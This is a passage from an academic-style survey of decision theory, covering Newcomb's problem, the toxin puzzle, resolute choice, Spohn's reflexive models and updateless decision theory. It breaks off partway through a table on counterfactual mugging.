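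Arntzenius and his co-authors defend the decision theory on the grounds that Eve can't bind herself. Meacham points out that this defence depends on what binding means. If binding means having the willpower to carry out a plan, it won't help an agent who always follows the theory, because she would have to depart from the theory to refuse the next piece. Binding helps only if it gives her an extra option at the start that leads directly to a plan's outcome. Eve could then choose "the first hundred pieces" as a single act.

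Meacham also shows that the defence would hurt causal theorists in other cases. It would excuse an evidential agent's losses from looking in the box, because she would avoid them if she could bind herself to one box before she looked. But if the predictor made his forecast before the agent was born, a causal agent can't influence it even if she can bind herself. She will still take both boxes and get about $1,000, so the defence doesn't excuse all of a causal agent's losses.

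Like Meacham, Wells rejects the defence. He doesn't see why doing well in a problem with a binding option should excuse a theory for doing badly in a different problem without one. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks defenders of the third position need no excuse. The case is built so that every step towards disaster is the best available act. Someone who cares only about the effects of acts should accept that agents who take those steps meet with disaster.

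Meacham also asks whether a decision theory recommends itself in such cases. A theory does so if, given an agent's present beliefs and desires, it rates the strategy of always following it at least as highly as any other strategy. We shouldn't expect this if the agent will forget something, acquire new desires or give in to temptation. But evidential decision theory also fails the test when both boxes are transparent, and causal decision theory fails it in Eve's case, although none of these things happens in either case. A follower of either theory can therefore rank later situations below her present one solely because she will be following the theory in them.

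### Foreseeing regret

Arntzenius (2007) suggests in *No Regrets* that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He names this maxim after Edith Piaf and formulates a version of it called Desire Reflection. Roughly, if an agent is certain that she will prefer one act to another after learning something, she should already prefer it. The principle allows for foreseeable changes of taste, according to a note in the published version. Arntzenius argues that evidential decision theory violates Desire Reflection and that standard causal decision theory does not.

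His example is a long series of baseball games, of which the Yankees win 90 per cent and the Red Sox the rest. The agent has to bet on one of the teams in each game.

| Bet | If she wins | If she loses | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees | $1 | −$2 | 70 cents |
| Red Sox | $2 | −$1 | −70 cents |

Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells an evidential agent whether she will win it. If he says she will win, she compares winning $2 on the Red Sox with winning $1 on the Yankees, and bets on the Red Sox. If he says she will lose, she compares losing $1 on the Red Sox with losing $2 on the Yankees, and still bets on the Red Sox. She loses 70 cents a game on average, and she can foresee this before the series begins. According to Arntzenius, a causal agent ignores the predictor because what he says has no bearing on which team is better. She bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents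 a game on average.

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price replied in 2012 that this comparison mixes two points of view. Before the predictor speaks, an evidential agent also expects the Yankees bet to do better, and her theory recommends it. After he has spoken, she expects the Red Sox bet to do better, and she is right. Everyone who hears "you will win" and bets on the Red Sox gets $2, while everyone who hears it and bets on the Yankees gets $1. So at both times she chooses the bet that does better among people with her information.

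The two comparisons give different results because the predictor doesn't say "win" equally often to both groups of bettors. People who bet on the Yankees hear it in 90 per cent of games, and people who bet on the Red Sox in only 10 per cent. This may also explain why Schwarz doubts, in *Desire Reflection*, that evidential decision theory violates the reflection principle for desire. He models the principle on van Fraassen's for belief: on the supposition that an act's desirability will later be x, its desirability should now be x. He argues that this follows from the reflection principle for beliefs, so a violation would be surprising. Evidential decision theory satisfies his principle in the baseball case. On the supposition that the predictor will say "win", betting on the Yankees is worth 1 to the agent now, as it will be then. But she can satisfy the principle and still be certain that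 her preference between the two bets will reverse.

The causal agent doesn't do as well as Arntzenius claims, either. Wells adds an option to pay a small fee to silence the predictor for the whole series. An evidential agent pays. Suppose a causal agent doesn't pay and hears that she will lose her next bet. If she expects to bet on the Yankees, she must conclude that the Red Sox will win, so she should bet on the Red Sox. If she expects to do that, she should switch back. She can't foresee that she will always bet on the Yankees, so she pays the fee too. A causal agent can therefore also have reason to avoid being told something true about her next choice.

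Some causal theorists reject the maxim itself. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce discusses cases in which any act an agent settles on will then look wrong to her. He maintains, against Arntzenius, that she can rationally choose an act she knows she will regret.

### A game with equal opportunities

Wells wanted a case in which evidential agents do worse than causal agents even though nobody favours either group. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000.

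| | Box contains the cheque | Box contains the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Takes it for free | $6,000 | −$4,000 |
| Buys it | $3,000 | −$7,000 |

After someone has tossed the coin and filled the box, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy it, then sets a light. If he expects her to take it for free and it contains the cheque, he turns the light on. If he expects her to buy it and it contains the invoice, he leaves the light off. Otherwise he tosses another coin to decide. The agent can look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to avoid looking.

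Assume, as Wells does to begin with, that the predictor is perfect. If the light is on and the agent buys the box, the predictor expected her to, and he would have left the light off if the box had contained the invoice. It must contain the cheque. If the light is on and she takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is only 2/3, because he always turns the light on for a cheque and half the time for an invoice. Similar reasoning gives her the figures for when the light is off. For an evidential agent, the options are then worth:

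| What she knows | Buying the box | Taking it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the light | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| The light is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| The light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

An evidential agent who looks will buy the box in either case, and before looking she thinks that buying is worth −$2,000. So she pays the $2,000, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks and then takes the box for free, because that is $3,000 better whatever the box contains. She gains $1,000 on average. The cheque is equally common for both agents. Wells concludes that the evidential agent is poorer because she chooses badly, and he gives up evidential decision theory.

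An evidential agent who could bind herself would look at the light and still take the box for free. Wells replies that the causal agent can't bind herself either and yet does better, so the inability to bind oneself can't explain the difference. He also agrees with John Pollock that a course of action is an option for someone only if she is certain she will carry it out if she tries. The evidential agent doubts she would refuse to buy the box after looking, so looking and then refusing isn't one of her options.

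Ahmed (2020) replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells hasn't described any single decision problem in which Wells's claim is true. Ahmed argues that four problems can be made out of the example, and that evidential agents do at least as well as causal ones in each. He also offers a case in which causal agents have the same opportunities as evidential ones but end up poorer. According to Weatherson (2024) in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Ahmed's complaint is that the two agents start in different situations. One knows that she will later follow evidential decision theory and the other knows that she won't, so they have different evidence about what will happen if they look.

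Weatherson thinks this reply proves too much. In Newcomb's problem, the one-boxer thinks the opaque box is probably full and the two-boxer thinks it is probably empty. If such differences make a comparison unfair, one-boxers can't cite their greater winnings in favor of one-boxing either.

The same consideration limits what Wells has shown. An agent in his game has to pay at the start because of what she would do later, and so does a causal agent who hears about Newcomb's problem in advance. Suppose that, before any box is filled, both a causal and an evidential agent can bind themselves to one-boxing for $500,000. The causal agent pays and expects $490,000, while the evidential agent pays nothing and expects $990,000. Wells could reply that this predictor still favors one-boxers, while the coin in his game favors neither agent. But in both cases, the agent who pays loses money because she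 can't rely on her later self to do what she now wants.

Weatherson has another case, which doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do later. A fair coin lands where only she can see it. She then says "Up" or "Down", and a demon who has already predicted her strategy hears her and guesses how the coin landed. If he learns nothing from what she says, or if it surprises him, he guesses at random. Her payoffs are:

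| Coin and choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should say "Up". After tails, an evidential agent reasons that if she says "Down", the demon will have predicted it and will guess correctly, which gets her 44. If she says "Up", he will have predicted that too and will guess at random, which gets her 34 on average. So she says "Down". But because she would do this after tails, the demon can infer from "Up" that the coin landed heads, so she never gets the 400 and averages 42.

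Versions of causal decision theory differ on what to do after tails. Gallow's version recommends "Up" after either result, so the demon always guesses at random and the average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127. Before the coin lands, an evidential agent should therefore pay up to 85 to bind herself to "Up".

Weatherson doesn't take this as an argument for Gallow's theory. If the payoff of 400 were instead less than 60, the evidential agent would do better on average, though neither agent would change their choice after tails. Which agent does better therefore depends on a payoff that has no bearing on the only choice they make differently. Weatherson concludes that such comparisons measure which theory would have been best to adopt at the beginning, and that evidential theorists can't consistently rely on them any more than Gallow can.

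### Buying boxes from a predictor

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has predicted the buyer's choice with 75 per cent accuracy and put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy.

At least one box must contain money, so the buyer's credences that each box contains money add up to at least 1. He is therefore at least 50 per cent confident about one of them. Buying that box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = 50 cents, so a causal agent buys it. But he knows when he pays that the box he buys contains money only if the seller was wrong, and that he therefore loses an average of 25 cents (0.25 × $3 − $1).

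In a second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday, so he can only predict his purchase. Because that purchase is correlated with the seller's prediction, he expects to lose 25 cents on it and pays the 20 cents to cancel. He therefore loses money for certain, although he could have refused every offer and lost nothing.

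This is a more serious problem for the third position than the price of binding. The causal theorist explained the wish to be a one-boxer as a wish to influence the forecast. Here the forecast has already been made by Monday, and the buyer knows he can't influence it. He learns nothing relevant between Monday and Tuesday and wants the same things, but on Monday he expects to lose from the purchase, and on Tuesday he will expect to profit from it. This change closely resembles the loss of correlation that Spohn calls a perspectival trap. It gives the buyer a reason to distrust his later choice, and that reason doesn't depend on causing anything in the past.

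Some causal theorists, including Schwarz, hold that an act is permissible only if it still looks best when the agent supposes that he will choose it. No option passes this test here. If the buyer settles on the first box, he should expect the money to be in the second, and if he settles on buying nothing, he should expect both boxes to be full. Schwarz has suggested that the agent should then be in a stable state of indecision. The obvious such state is an even split between the two boxes, in which each purchase still seems to be worth at least 50 cents. The buyer then hesitates before he buys but still loses 25 cents on average.

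The buyer would do better to choose a box by tossing a fair coin. The seller couldn't foresee the result, so the buyer would find $3 at least half the time and make an average profit of at least 50 cents. Schwarz has argued that ideally rational agents need to be able to randomise. Meacham thinks that view is clearly false, for much the same reason that he rejects the excuse about binding. Tossing a coin also changes the case, since the seller couldn't then predict the buyer's choice correctly 75 per cent of the time.

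An agent can also do better by leaving a later choice open when something is correlated with that choice. In a post titled *A plan you shouldn't follow*, Schwarz describes an agent who has to choose between two doors. Behind the left door is a box with $7. Behind the right door are a black box and a white box, and a psychologist has put $10 in the one she thinks the agent would take. The agent has no idea which one that is. If the agent evaluates complete plans, "right, then black" and "right, then white" are each worth $5, so she should go left for the $7. But if she goes right and lets her later self choose the box, she can expect to get the $10. She will do better this way than by following any plan she can make now, although her later self will have no better information about the boxes.

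### Whether success can judge a theory

Greene proposes treating a dispute between decision theories as one about how to design an experiment. To find out what a drug does, a pharmacist varies the drug and holds everything else constant. In Newcomb's problem, one can vary either the agent's act or the agent's decision theory.

An experiment that varies the act holds the contents of the boxes constant, because the act has no effect on them. Everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than they would have got by taking one. An experiment that varies the theory must begin when the agent can adopt a theory, which is before the prediction. Agents whose theory recommends taking one box then tend to get a million dollars. Greene's experiment gives the same result when both boxes are transparent, but in that case evidential agents end up as poor as causal ones.

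Greene prefers the second experiment. He finds it odd that rationality should hinder an agent once we have allowed for bad luck, false beliefs and limited abilities. He also rejects a common defence of two-boxing, that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards agents it expects to one-box, whichever theory leads them to do so. A demon who killed everyone who followed causal decision theory would prove nothing about the theory, just as poisoning patients who take a flu drug wouldn't show that the drug is ineffective.

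His test doesn't always favour the agent who ignores causes. Suppose a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Neither smoking nor adopting a theory that recommends it can give anyone the lesion, so an agent who refuses to smoke only misses some pleasure. If the predictor made his forecast before the agent was born, adopting a theory can't influence it either. Greene says such a case tests whatever produced the agent, not her decision theory.

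Schwarz objects that success depends on which problems an agent happens to face. In a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1 million in the opaque box only if she has found that the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the new game. If the demon is right 99 times in 100, people who would two-box in the original problem can expect $991,000 in the new game, and people who would one-box can expect $11,000. Two-boxers therefore expect $980,000 more than one-boxers in this game, and $979,000 less in the original. Greene's restriction doesn't exclude this game, because the demon responds to what people would do, not to which theory they follow.

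Greene suspects that no decision theory does best in every suitable problem, so anyone applying his test needs a view about which problems matter. One reader of Schwarz's post replied that games like Newcomb's problem are common in everyday life, since people often decide whether to trust someone by judging her character, whereas demons who take revenge on one-boxers are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so their ordinary choices may not have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem.

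Even if the reader is right, a defender of the third position can accept every result of Greene's second experiment. The defender can agree that an agent does better by becoming a one-boxer before the prediction, but deny that this determines what the agent should do once the boxes are full. To answer this objection, Greene has to explain why an agent choosing on Tuesday should rely on an experiment that began before the prediction.

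## The view that the earlier standpoint should govern

Defenders of the fourth position think an agent can keep to her best plan by resolve alone, without outside constraints such as paying someone to lock her money away. The dinner guest would get −30 if he could do this, but drunkenness impairs his judgement as well as his resolve, which complicates his case. The two sides have mostly argued about a puzzle in which the later self is unimpaired.

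### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka published the puzzle in 1983. In Spohn's (2012) version, from *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, a scientist offers an agent $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, she intends to drink a glass of toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner reads her intention at midnight, and the payment depends only on the reading. Once she has the money, she is free not to drink.

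In Kavka's own version, the agent is offered a million dollars for a day's illness. *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions* (Fumagalli 2021) quotes this version at length. Kavka also rules out tricks, so the agent can't hire a hypnotist, arrange a penalty for not drinking, or make herself forget the terms.

Suppose the illness is as bad for her as losing $500. The possible results are then:

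| | Drinks at noon | Doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to drink at midnight | $9,500 | $10,000 |
| Didn't intend to drink | −$500 | $0 |

The agent knows tonight that at noon, not drinking will be $500 better, whatever the scanner found. If she expects to do what will then be best, she expects not to drink, and she can hardly intend to do something she is sure she won't do. So she gets nothing, although she would gladly accept a few hours' sickness for $10,000.

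Her problem differs from that of Ulysses because her desires don't change. Both tonight and tomorrow, she likes money and dislikes being ill.

Fumagalli sorts the answers into two camps by which payoffs they count. "Localists", including Kavka, count only what the agent can still gain or lose from the present choice onwards, so they think she can't rationally form the intention to drink. "Globalists" count what she gets over the whole problem. They can't recommend the $10,000 result, because nobody can plan to intend to drink and then not drink. They recommend intending to drink and then drinking, which gets her $9,500, because the only other plan she can adopt gets her nothing.

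### Resolute choice

The best-known globalist theory is McClennen's account of resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, explains it using three conditions that McClennen formulated:

- Dynamic consistency: if a plan is acceptable at the start, what remains of it must still be acceptable at each later choice.
- Coincidence of normal and extensive form: the agent should aim for the same outcome whether she reaches it by several choices or settles everything with one.
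- Separability: at each later choice, she should accept only what she would accept if she were facing that choice for the first time.

Each condition seems reasonable, but some agents can't satisfy all three. In Verbeek's example, an agent can take B now, or give up B and choose later between A and C. While all three are available, she prefers A to B and B to C. Once B is gone, she will prefer C to A.

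A naive chooser passes up B in order to get A, changes her mind and ends up with C, so she violates dynamic consistency. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and takes B, but she violates the second condition, because she would have taken A if she could have had it with a single choice. A resolute chooser passes up B and then takes A. She gets what she most wanted at the start and violates only separability. McClennen concludes that separability is the condition to give up.

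This argument assumes, as McClennen and Gauthier both hold, that a way of choosing is rational if it gets agents more of what they want. But in the toxin puzzle, this standard favours the wrong chooser. A sophisticated agent gets $0, a resolute one gets $9,500, and a naive one gets the full $10,000. The naive agent assumes she will drink, so she sincerely intends to, and then she changes her mind at noon. Her success depends on not foreseeing that change, and few people would call her way of choosing rational.

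Verbeek takes a more general objection from David Velleman. Success is a good reason to choose one plan over another, but an agent who also chose her standard of rational choice for its success would already need a standard to make that choice. The toxin agent would say tonight that resoluteness pays, but at noon she would say that it costs $500. Verbeek concludes that success has some bearing on whether a way of choosing is acceptable, but is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that each of the three ways can be acceptable in some circumstances.

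### Gauthier's test

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, starts from a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will ripen next week, and his neighbour's a week later. Suppose each gains 10 from getting help with his harvest and loses 4 by giving it, so that both end up 6 better off if they help each other. But the farmer will sell his farm after the harvest and retire to Florida, so once he has been helped, he would lose 4 and gain nothing by helping in return. His neighbour knows this and doesn't help, and both get 0.

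The farmer is a bad liar, so only a sincere assurance would persuade his neighbour, and he can't give one if he expects not to return the help. Gauthier thinks the farmer's mistake is to judge each act only by its consequences from then on. In his view, the farmer should ask which way of deliberating would make his life go best, counting both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible. If he deliberates in a way that leads him to return help, he can give a sincere assurance and gain 6. Gauthier infers that deliberating this way is rational, and that returning the help is therefore rational too.

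Gauthier doesn't think people should keep every commitment. Someone might promise a friend that she will meet him tomorrow, come what may, having forgotten that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Gauthier's test is to compare how the agent now expects her life to go if she keeps the commitment with how it would have gone if she had never made one. If keeping it is at least as good, she should choose the best act compatible with it. Otherwise the commitment was foolish, and she should do whatever is now best.

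An agent should sometimes keep a commitment even if she could have made a better one. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something worth more than that to him, then realises the owner would have taken $50. He should still pay the $100, because he is better off than if he had made no offer. If he felt free to break any agreement he could have improved on, nobody would deal with him.

On this view, the agent in the toxin puzzle should drink, because drinking leaves her with $9,500 and without the commitment she would have had nothing. Gauthier adds an argument about binding. Suppose she could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin. If that were the only way to convince the scientist, she should do it for enough money. Making up her mind to drink would achieve the same thing without the uncomfortable night. His opponents can agree that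 it would be good for her to make up her mind, and still deny that she has any reason to drink. Gauthier replies that, on their view, she would have to outwit her own rationality.

His test gives a different result for threats. Suppose the farmer and his neighbour maintain a lane together, and the neighbour proposes to stop. The lane is worth 6 to the farmer, and maintaining it costs him 2 if they share the work and 4 if he does it alone. The farmer threatens to let the lane go to ruin if the neighbour stops. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he gets 0. Without the threat, he would have maintained the lane himself and got 2. So he shouldn't carry it out, and since he knows this, he can't sincerely threaten. The new test therefore excludes the principle Gauthier used in 1984 to defend nuclear deterrence, that it can be rational to carry out a threat if it was rational to make it.

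MacIntosh points out in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* that Gauthier's new test also excludes some kinds of cooperation. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the other player moves first. He is 80 per cent likely to cooperate if the agent is certain to cooperate whatever he does. If she isn't, both will defect. Committing herself is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 to her, and not committing herself is worth 1. But if he defects, keeping the commitment will leave her with 0 instead of 1, so she should break it by Gauthier's test. Because she knows this, she can't commit herself in the first place. The test lets the earlier standpoint govern only if the commitment has turned out to benefit her.

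### What is left of the decision at noon

An agent who evaluates her options afresh at noon still finds no reason to drink, and critics think this is the right evaluation. Ferrero (2006), in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, recalls Sartre's gambler, who has resolved never to gamble again. When he next gets the chance to play, he realises that his resolution is only a memory and that nothing prevents him from playing. Ferrero stresses that the gambler isn't weak-willed. Anyone who can bind herself by an act of will can release herself in the same way, and McClennen accepted that a resolute agent seems able to do this.

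MacIntosh argues that Gauthier's own standard recommends untying them. Before midnight, the way of deliberating that serves the agent best is one that will lead her to drink the toxin. By eleven the next morning she has been paid, and a way of deliberating that lets her pour it away would now leave her $500 better off. If ways of deliberating are rational because they serve her aims, she should change hers before noon. Gauthier replied in correspondence that someone whose commitments lapse like this never had the most advantageous way of deliberating. MacIntosh agrees, but he doesn't think Gauthier has described one that would last through the morning while her aims stay the same.

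MacIntosh's own solution is that the agent should change her aims. Tonight she should come to care more about carrying out her decision than about avoiding a few hours' illness. Drinking will then serve her desires at noon, so a fresh evaluation will favour it. This works only if she can acquire the new desire when she needs it. MacIntosh also concedes a good deal to the third position, since the agent's desires at noon are what justify drinking.

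Other critics reject Gauthier's step from a rational intention to a rational act. Lewis, responding to Gauthier on deterrence in *Devil's Bargains*, says he judges the two separately and would infer neither from the other. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that even if it is rational to intend to drink the toxin, this doesn't make it rational to drink it. On this view, an agent can have an excellent reason to form an intention and no reason to act on it. Even if this view is correct, knowing it won't help the agent get the money.

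Ferrero's account of ordinary decisions suggests why the toxin puzzle is unusual. A philosopher decides today to spill ink during tomorrow's lecture because it will illustrate her main point. Tomorrow she can rely on her memory of that decision instead of thinking it through again, because her reasons for spilling the ink will still hold. In the toxin puzzle, the reason for deciding to drink is the money, but by noon drinking has no effect on whether the agent gets it. Her memory of deciding therefore gives her no indirect evidence that drinking is a good idea.

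Fumagalli takes a middle position. He agrees with the globalists that an agent should judge an intention by all the consequences of forming it and acting on it. But he thinks that whether she can rationally form it depends on how much control she has over her intentions. Someone who can keep to a decision until noon can rationally decide to drink, while someone whose resolve disappears whenever she reconsiders cannot. This explains why resoluteness is worth having, but it does less to explain why a resolute agent who reconsiders at noon should go on to make herself ill.

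### Spohn's early decision

Spohn thinks she shouldn't be asking. He had defended two-boxing since 1976, but he came to think that two-boxers sound self-pitying when they complain that irrationality is rewarded. He remained a causal decision theorist, but in 2012 he argued that causal theorists should take one box and drink the toxin, because the usual causal models leave something out.

The usual model includes the agent's possible acts and the events she cares about, but not the decision itself. Her acts have no causes in the model, since she is the one who will determine them. A prediction made yesterday isn't an effect of today's act either, so the two are independent in the model, and two-boxing is the rational choice. Spohn calls a model "reflexive" if it includes the decision as a separate variable, which stands for the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention.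 A decision can have effects besides the act that carries it out. People's faces and gestures often reveal what they have decided before they act, and the scanner in the toxin puzzle detects only the decision.

If the agent decides only at noon, her decision affects whether she drinks but not the scanner's reading, so she should decide not to drink. But the scientist asked her to decide before midnight. If she does, her decision causes both the reading and what she does at noon. Deciding to drink then gains her $9,500, while deciding not to drink gains her nothing, so a causal theorist should decide to drink.

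At noon she walks in, picks up the glass and drinks without choosing again. For Spohn, being "decided" includes intending to keep to the decision until the time comes and refusing to reconsider it. In 1999, he had handled later evaluations by ranking the standpoints they came from, but here there is no later evaluation to rank.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If an early decision causes both the prediction and the act, deciding to take one box is again worth $990,000, and deciding to take both is worth $11,000.

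Ellery Eells had already put the decision into the model in 1982, but he still recommended taking both boxes. He thought some further factor must explain why predictions and acts are correlated. This factor influences the prediction directly, but it can influence the act only by influencing the agent's decision. Eells assumes that the agent knows her own beliefs and desires when she decides. If the factor is a character trait, her act then gives her no further evidence about whether she has it. Suppose her beliefs and desires make her 80 per cent confident that she has the trait, and the predictor puts the million in the box for exactly those people who have it. She should then be 80 per cent confident that the million is there, whichever act she considers.

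| Model | What the prediction depends on | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eells | A trait that also influences her decision | $800,000 | $801,000 |
| Spohn | Her decision | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Spohn compares this with two stories about smoking. In the first, which resembles Eells's model, a gene has the role of the lesion in Greene's case, so someone who wants to smoke may as well do so. In the second, which resembles Spohn's model, the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, so she has a causal reason not to have the desire.

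To connect his model with the usual one, Spohn takes the decision back out. Because the decision was a common cause of the act and the prediction, the two remain correlated without it, and he represents this correlation by an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow runs backwards in time, but Spohn says it reflects only the missing common cause, not backward causation.

The direction of the arrow matters because an agent who is choosing an act has to ignore its causes, so Spohn deletes every arrow that leads to an act. If he had drawn this one forwards, from the prediction to the act, he would have had to delete it too, and two-boxing would have come out best. He defends his choice by pointing out that a decision may have one side effect before the act and another after it, and he sees no reason to keep the connection with the later one but drop the connection with the earlier one.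 This is convincing if the agent decided before the prediction, but drawing the arrow this way can't establish that she did.

### Having been decided all along

In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for an early decision. In Newcomb's problem, people usually imagine an agent who first hears about the game when she is standing in front of the boxes, so it is hard to see how she could have decided earlier.

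Spohn suggests that the agent in Newcomb's problem was committed to taking one box all along, just by being rational, and that she discovers this when she deliberates. The predictor foresaw her choice by observing how consistently rational she was. Spohn admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account of the problem, though he says it is the only weak part and doesn't affect his account of the toxin puzzle. He compares the commitment to beliefs people hold without having considered them. Most people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa, even if they have never thought about it, and someone who thinks about a choice often finds that she had already made it.

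I think the analogy fails to separate Spohn's model from Eells's. Someone who has never considered the game may well have a character that would lead her to take one box, but that character is just the sort of hidden factor Eells described. If the predictor detected that character and she decides in front of the boxes, Eells's model is the right one and she should take both. Spohn's argument requires the earlier state to be the decision itself, and it isn't clear what independent reason there is to count it as one.

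Spohn's own rules add to the difficulty. In a reflexive model, each act depends on exactly one decision. Spohn accepts that people sometimes decide twice about the same thing, like a woman who sincerely promises to marry a man and firmly refuses two weeks later. But he says nobody can foresee this in her own case, because to expect a second decision is to admit that the first wasn't really a decision. An agent who still treats the question as open when she faces the boxes seems to admit that she hasn't really decided yet. If she then finds that she had been committed to two-boxing, Spohn can tell her that a commitment to one-boxing would have been better, but two-boxers already agree with that.

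Spohn's argument is much stronger if the agent hears about the game before the prediction. She can then make up her mind in time to influence the predictor, and the previous section's causal theorists agreed that she should do so if she can. Spohn adds that she doesn't need to turn herself into an automaton to do it. That depends on whether a decision can rule out reconsideration and still be hers to keep or abandon.

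### Credences about one's own acts

Spohn's causal models rest on a principle he first defended in 1977, that a deliberating agent has no credences about the acts she is choosing between. Isaac Levi supported the same principle with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, the agent can infer what she will do only after her beliefs and desires have determined her intention, so a credence about the act would come too late to help her choose it.

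Betting illustrates the difficulty. Suppose someone asks an agent how confident she is that she will raise her hand in the next minute, and offers her a $10 bet at even odds that she will. She can win by taking the bet and raising her hand, so her willingness to bet shows what she has decided to do rather than how confident she was before deciding.

The principle supports the rule that what an agent can't influence must be independent of her acts. If the model assigns no probabilities to her acts, it can't represent them as depending on anything else, so it has to treat them as uncaused. This is why her calculations leave out the prediction. Anyone who wants an agent to reason "I will probably take both boxes, so the box is probably empty" while she is still choosing has to reject the principle.

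There are obvious reasons to doubt it, since people constantly predict their own actions. Someone can be sure that she will brush her teeth tonight or drive on the correct side of the road tomorrow. An agent usually knows more about herself than about other people, whose acts she predicts without difficulty. She also predicts her own acts whenever she adopts a strategy. For example, if she plans to accept a bet if a friend says "win", her plan implies how likely she is to accept it.

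Włodek Rabinowicz examined the arguments for the principle in 2002. According to Spohn, the argument Rabinowicz found stronger is that an agent can work out the best act without any credences about what she will do, so a model of her decision doesn't need them. Spohn kept this argument but drew a narrower conclusion from it. His reflexive models assign probabilities to everything, including the agent's own acts. The probabilities of the acts she is now deciding about disappear only when one removes her present decision from the model to see what her choice depends on.

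The restricted principle describes how the buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example can predict on Monday what he will buy and ignore that prediction on Tuesday, but it doesn't justify ignoring the prediction. Even if he doesn't need a credence that he will buy the first box, he may still need to know how likely the box is to be empty if he buys it.

### Choosing a policy

In Spohn's account, the agent decides early. A group of writers outside academic philosophy, thinking partly of artificial agents, proposed that she should choose as if she were deciding early, whether or not she actually did.

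Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, treats a decision as the result of a computation. If a predictor works out what an agent will do by running the same computation, the agent's act and the prediction must match, just as two calculators given the same sum show the same answer. The agent should therefore choose the result that is best given that it will determine both her act and the prediction. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and she cooperates with a psychological twin. A computation has no date, so the theory avoids Spohn's problem of finding a decision before the prediction. But it needs an explanation of how a choice made today can settle a past fact without causing it.

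Yudkowsky doesn't think every correlation matters. In his version of the smoking gene problem, most people who chew gum have a gene that causes fatal throat abscesses, but chewing itself lowers the death rate, from 99 to 89 per cent among people with the gene. Hearing that a friend chews gum is bad news, but she should keep chewing. To distinguish this case from Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky asks what an irrevocable resolution would achieve. If an agent resolves before the prediction to take one box, the predictor will put the million in it, whereas resolving not to chew gum will not change her genes.

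Wei Dai's updateless decision theory goes further. According to the Alignment Forum, the agent should find the policy that is best by the beliefs she had before making any observations, then do what that policy prescribes for whatever she has observed. Under causal and evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that is best by her current beliefs.

The agent has to choose the whole policy at once. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows her the result and offers her $10 or $20. He also simulates what she would have chosen after the other result, and he pays her nothing if the two choices differ. If she judges each act separately and expects her simulated counterpart to take $10, she should take $10 too. If she compares policies, she should always choose $20, because that gets her $20, while always choosing $10 gets her $10 and choosing differently after each result gets her nothing.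 In Wei Dai's first version of the theory, the agent judged acts separately and could end up with only $10. He corrected this by having her choose a policy.

Like Yudkowsky's theory, the closely related functional decision theory uses causal diagrams to work out what would follow if the agent's calculation had a different result. Wei Dai prefers to suppose a result and work out what it makes likely. Both approaches require an agent to consider results that her calculation can't have. According to the Alignment Forum, nobody has yet properly formalised the theory of logical uncertainty that a full version would need.

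Updateless agents also carry out threats. Suppose Alice loses 10 if Bob steals from her and another 20 if she takes revenge. Bob has a 5 per cent chance of stealing from her if she is disposed to take revenge, and a 90 per cent chance if she isn't. Her expected loss is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 under the vengeful policy and 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the forgiving one. So she should adopt the vengeful policy and take revenge if Bob steals anyway. Under Gauthier's later test, she should not take revenge, because by then she would have been better off if she had never made the threat.

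### Paying after the coin has landed

The hardest case for updateless decision theory is counterfactual mugging. Omega, a highly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays her $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that she would have paid the $100 after tails. Omega explains these rules and tells her that the coin landed tails. For simplicity, we can assume that the prediction is always right.

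Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs the agent $100 and gains her nothing. An updateless agent still pays. Causal and evidential agents refuse, although both would have agreed to pay if someone had asked them early enough.

Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent's brain and simulating her. How early "early enough" is depends on the theory:

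| When she can commit herself to paying | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Updateless agent |
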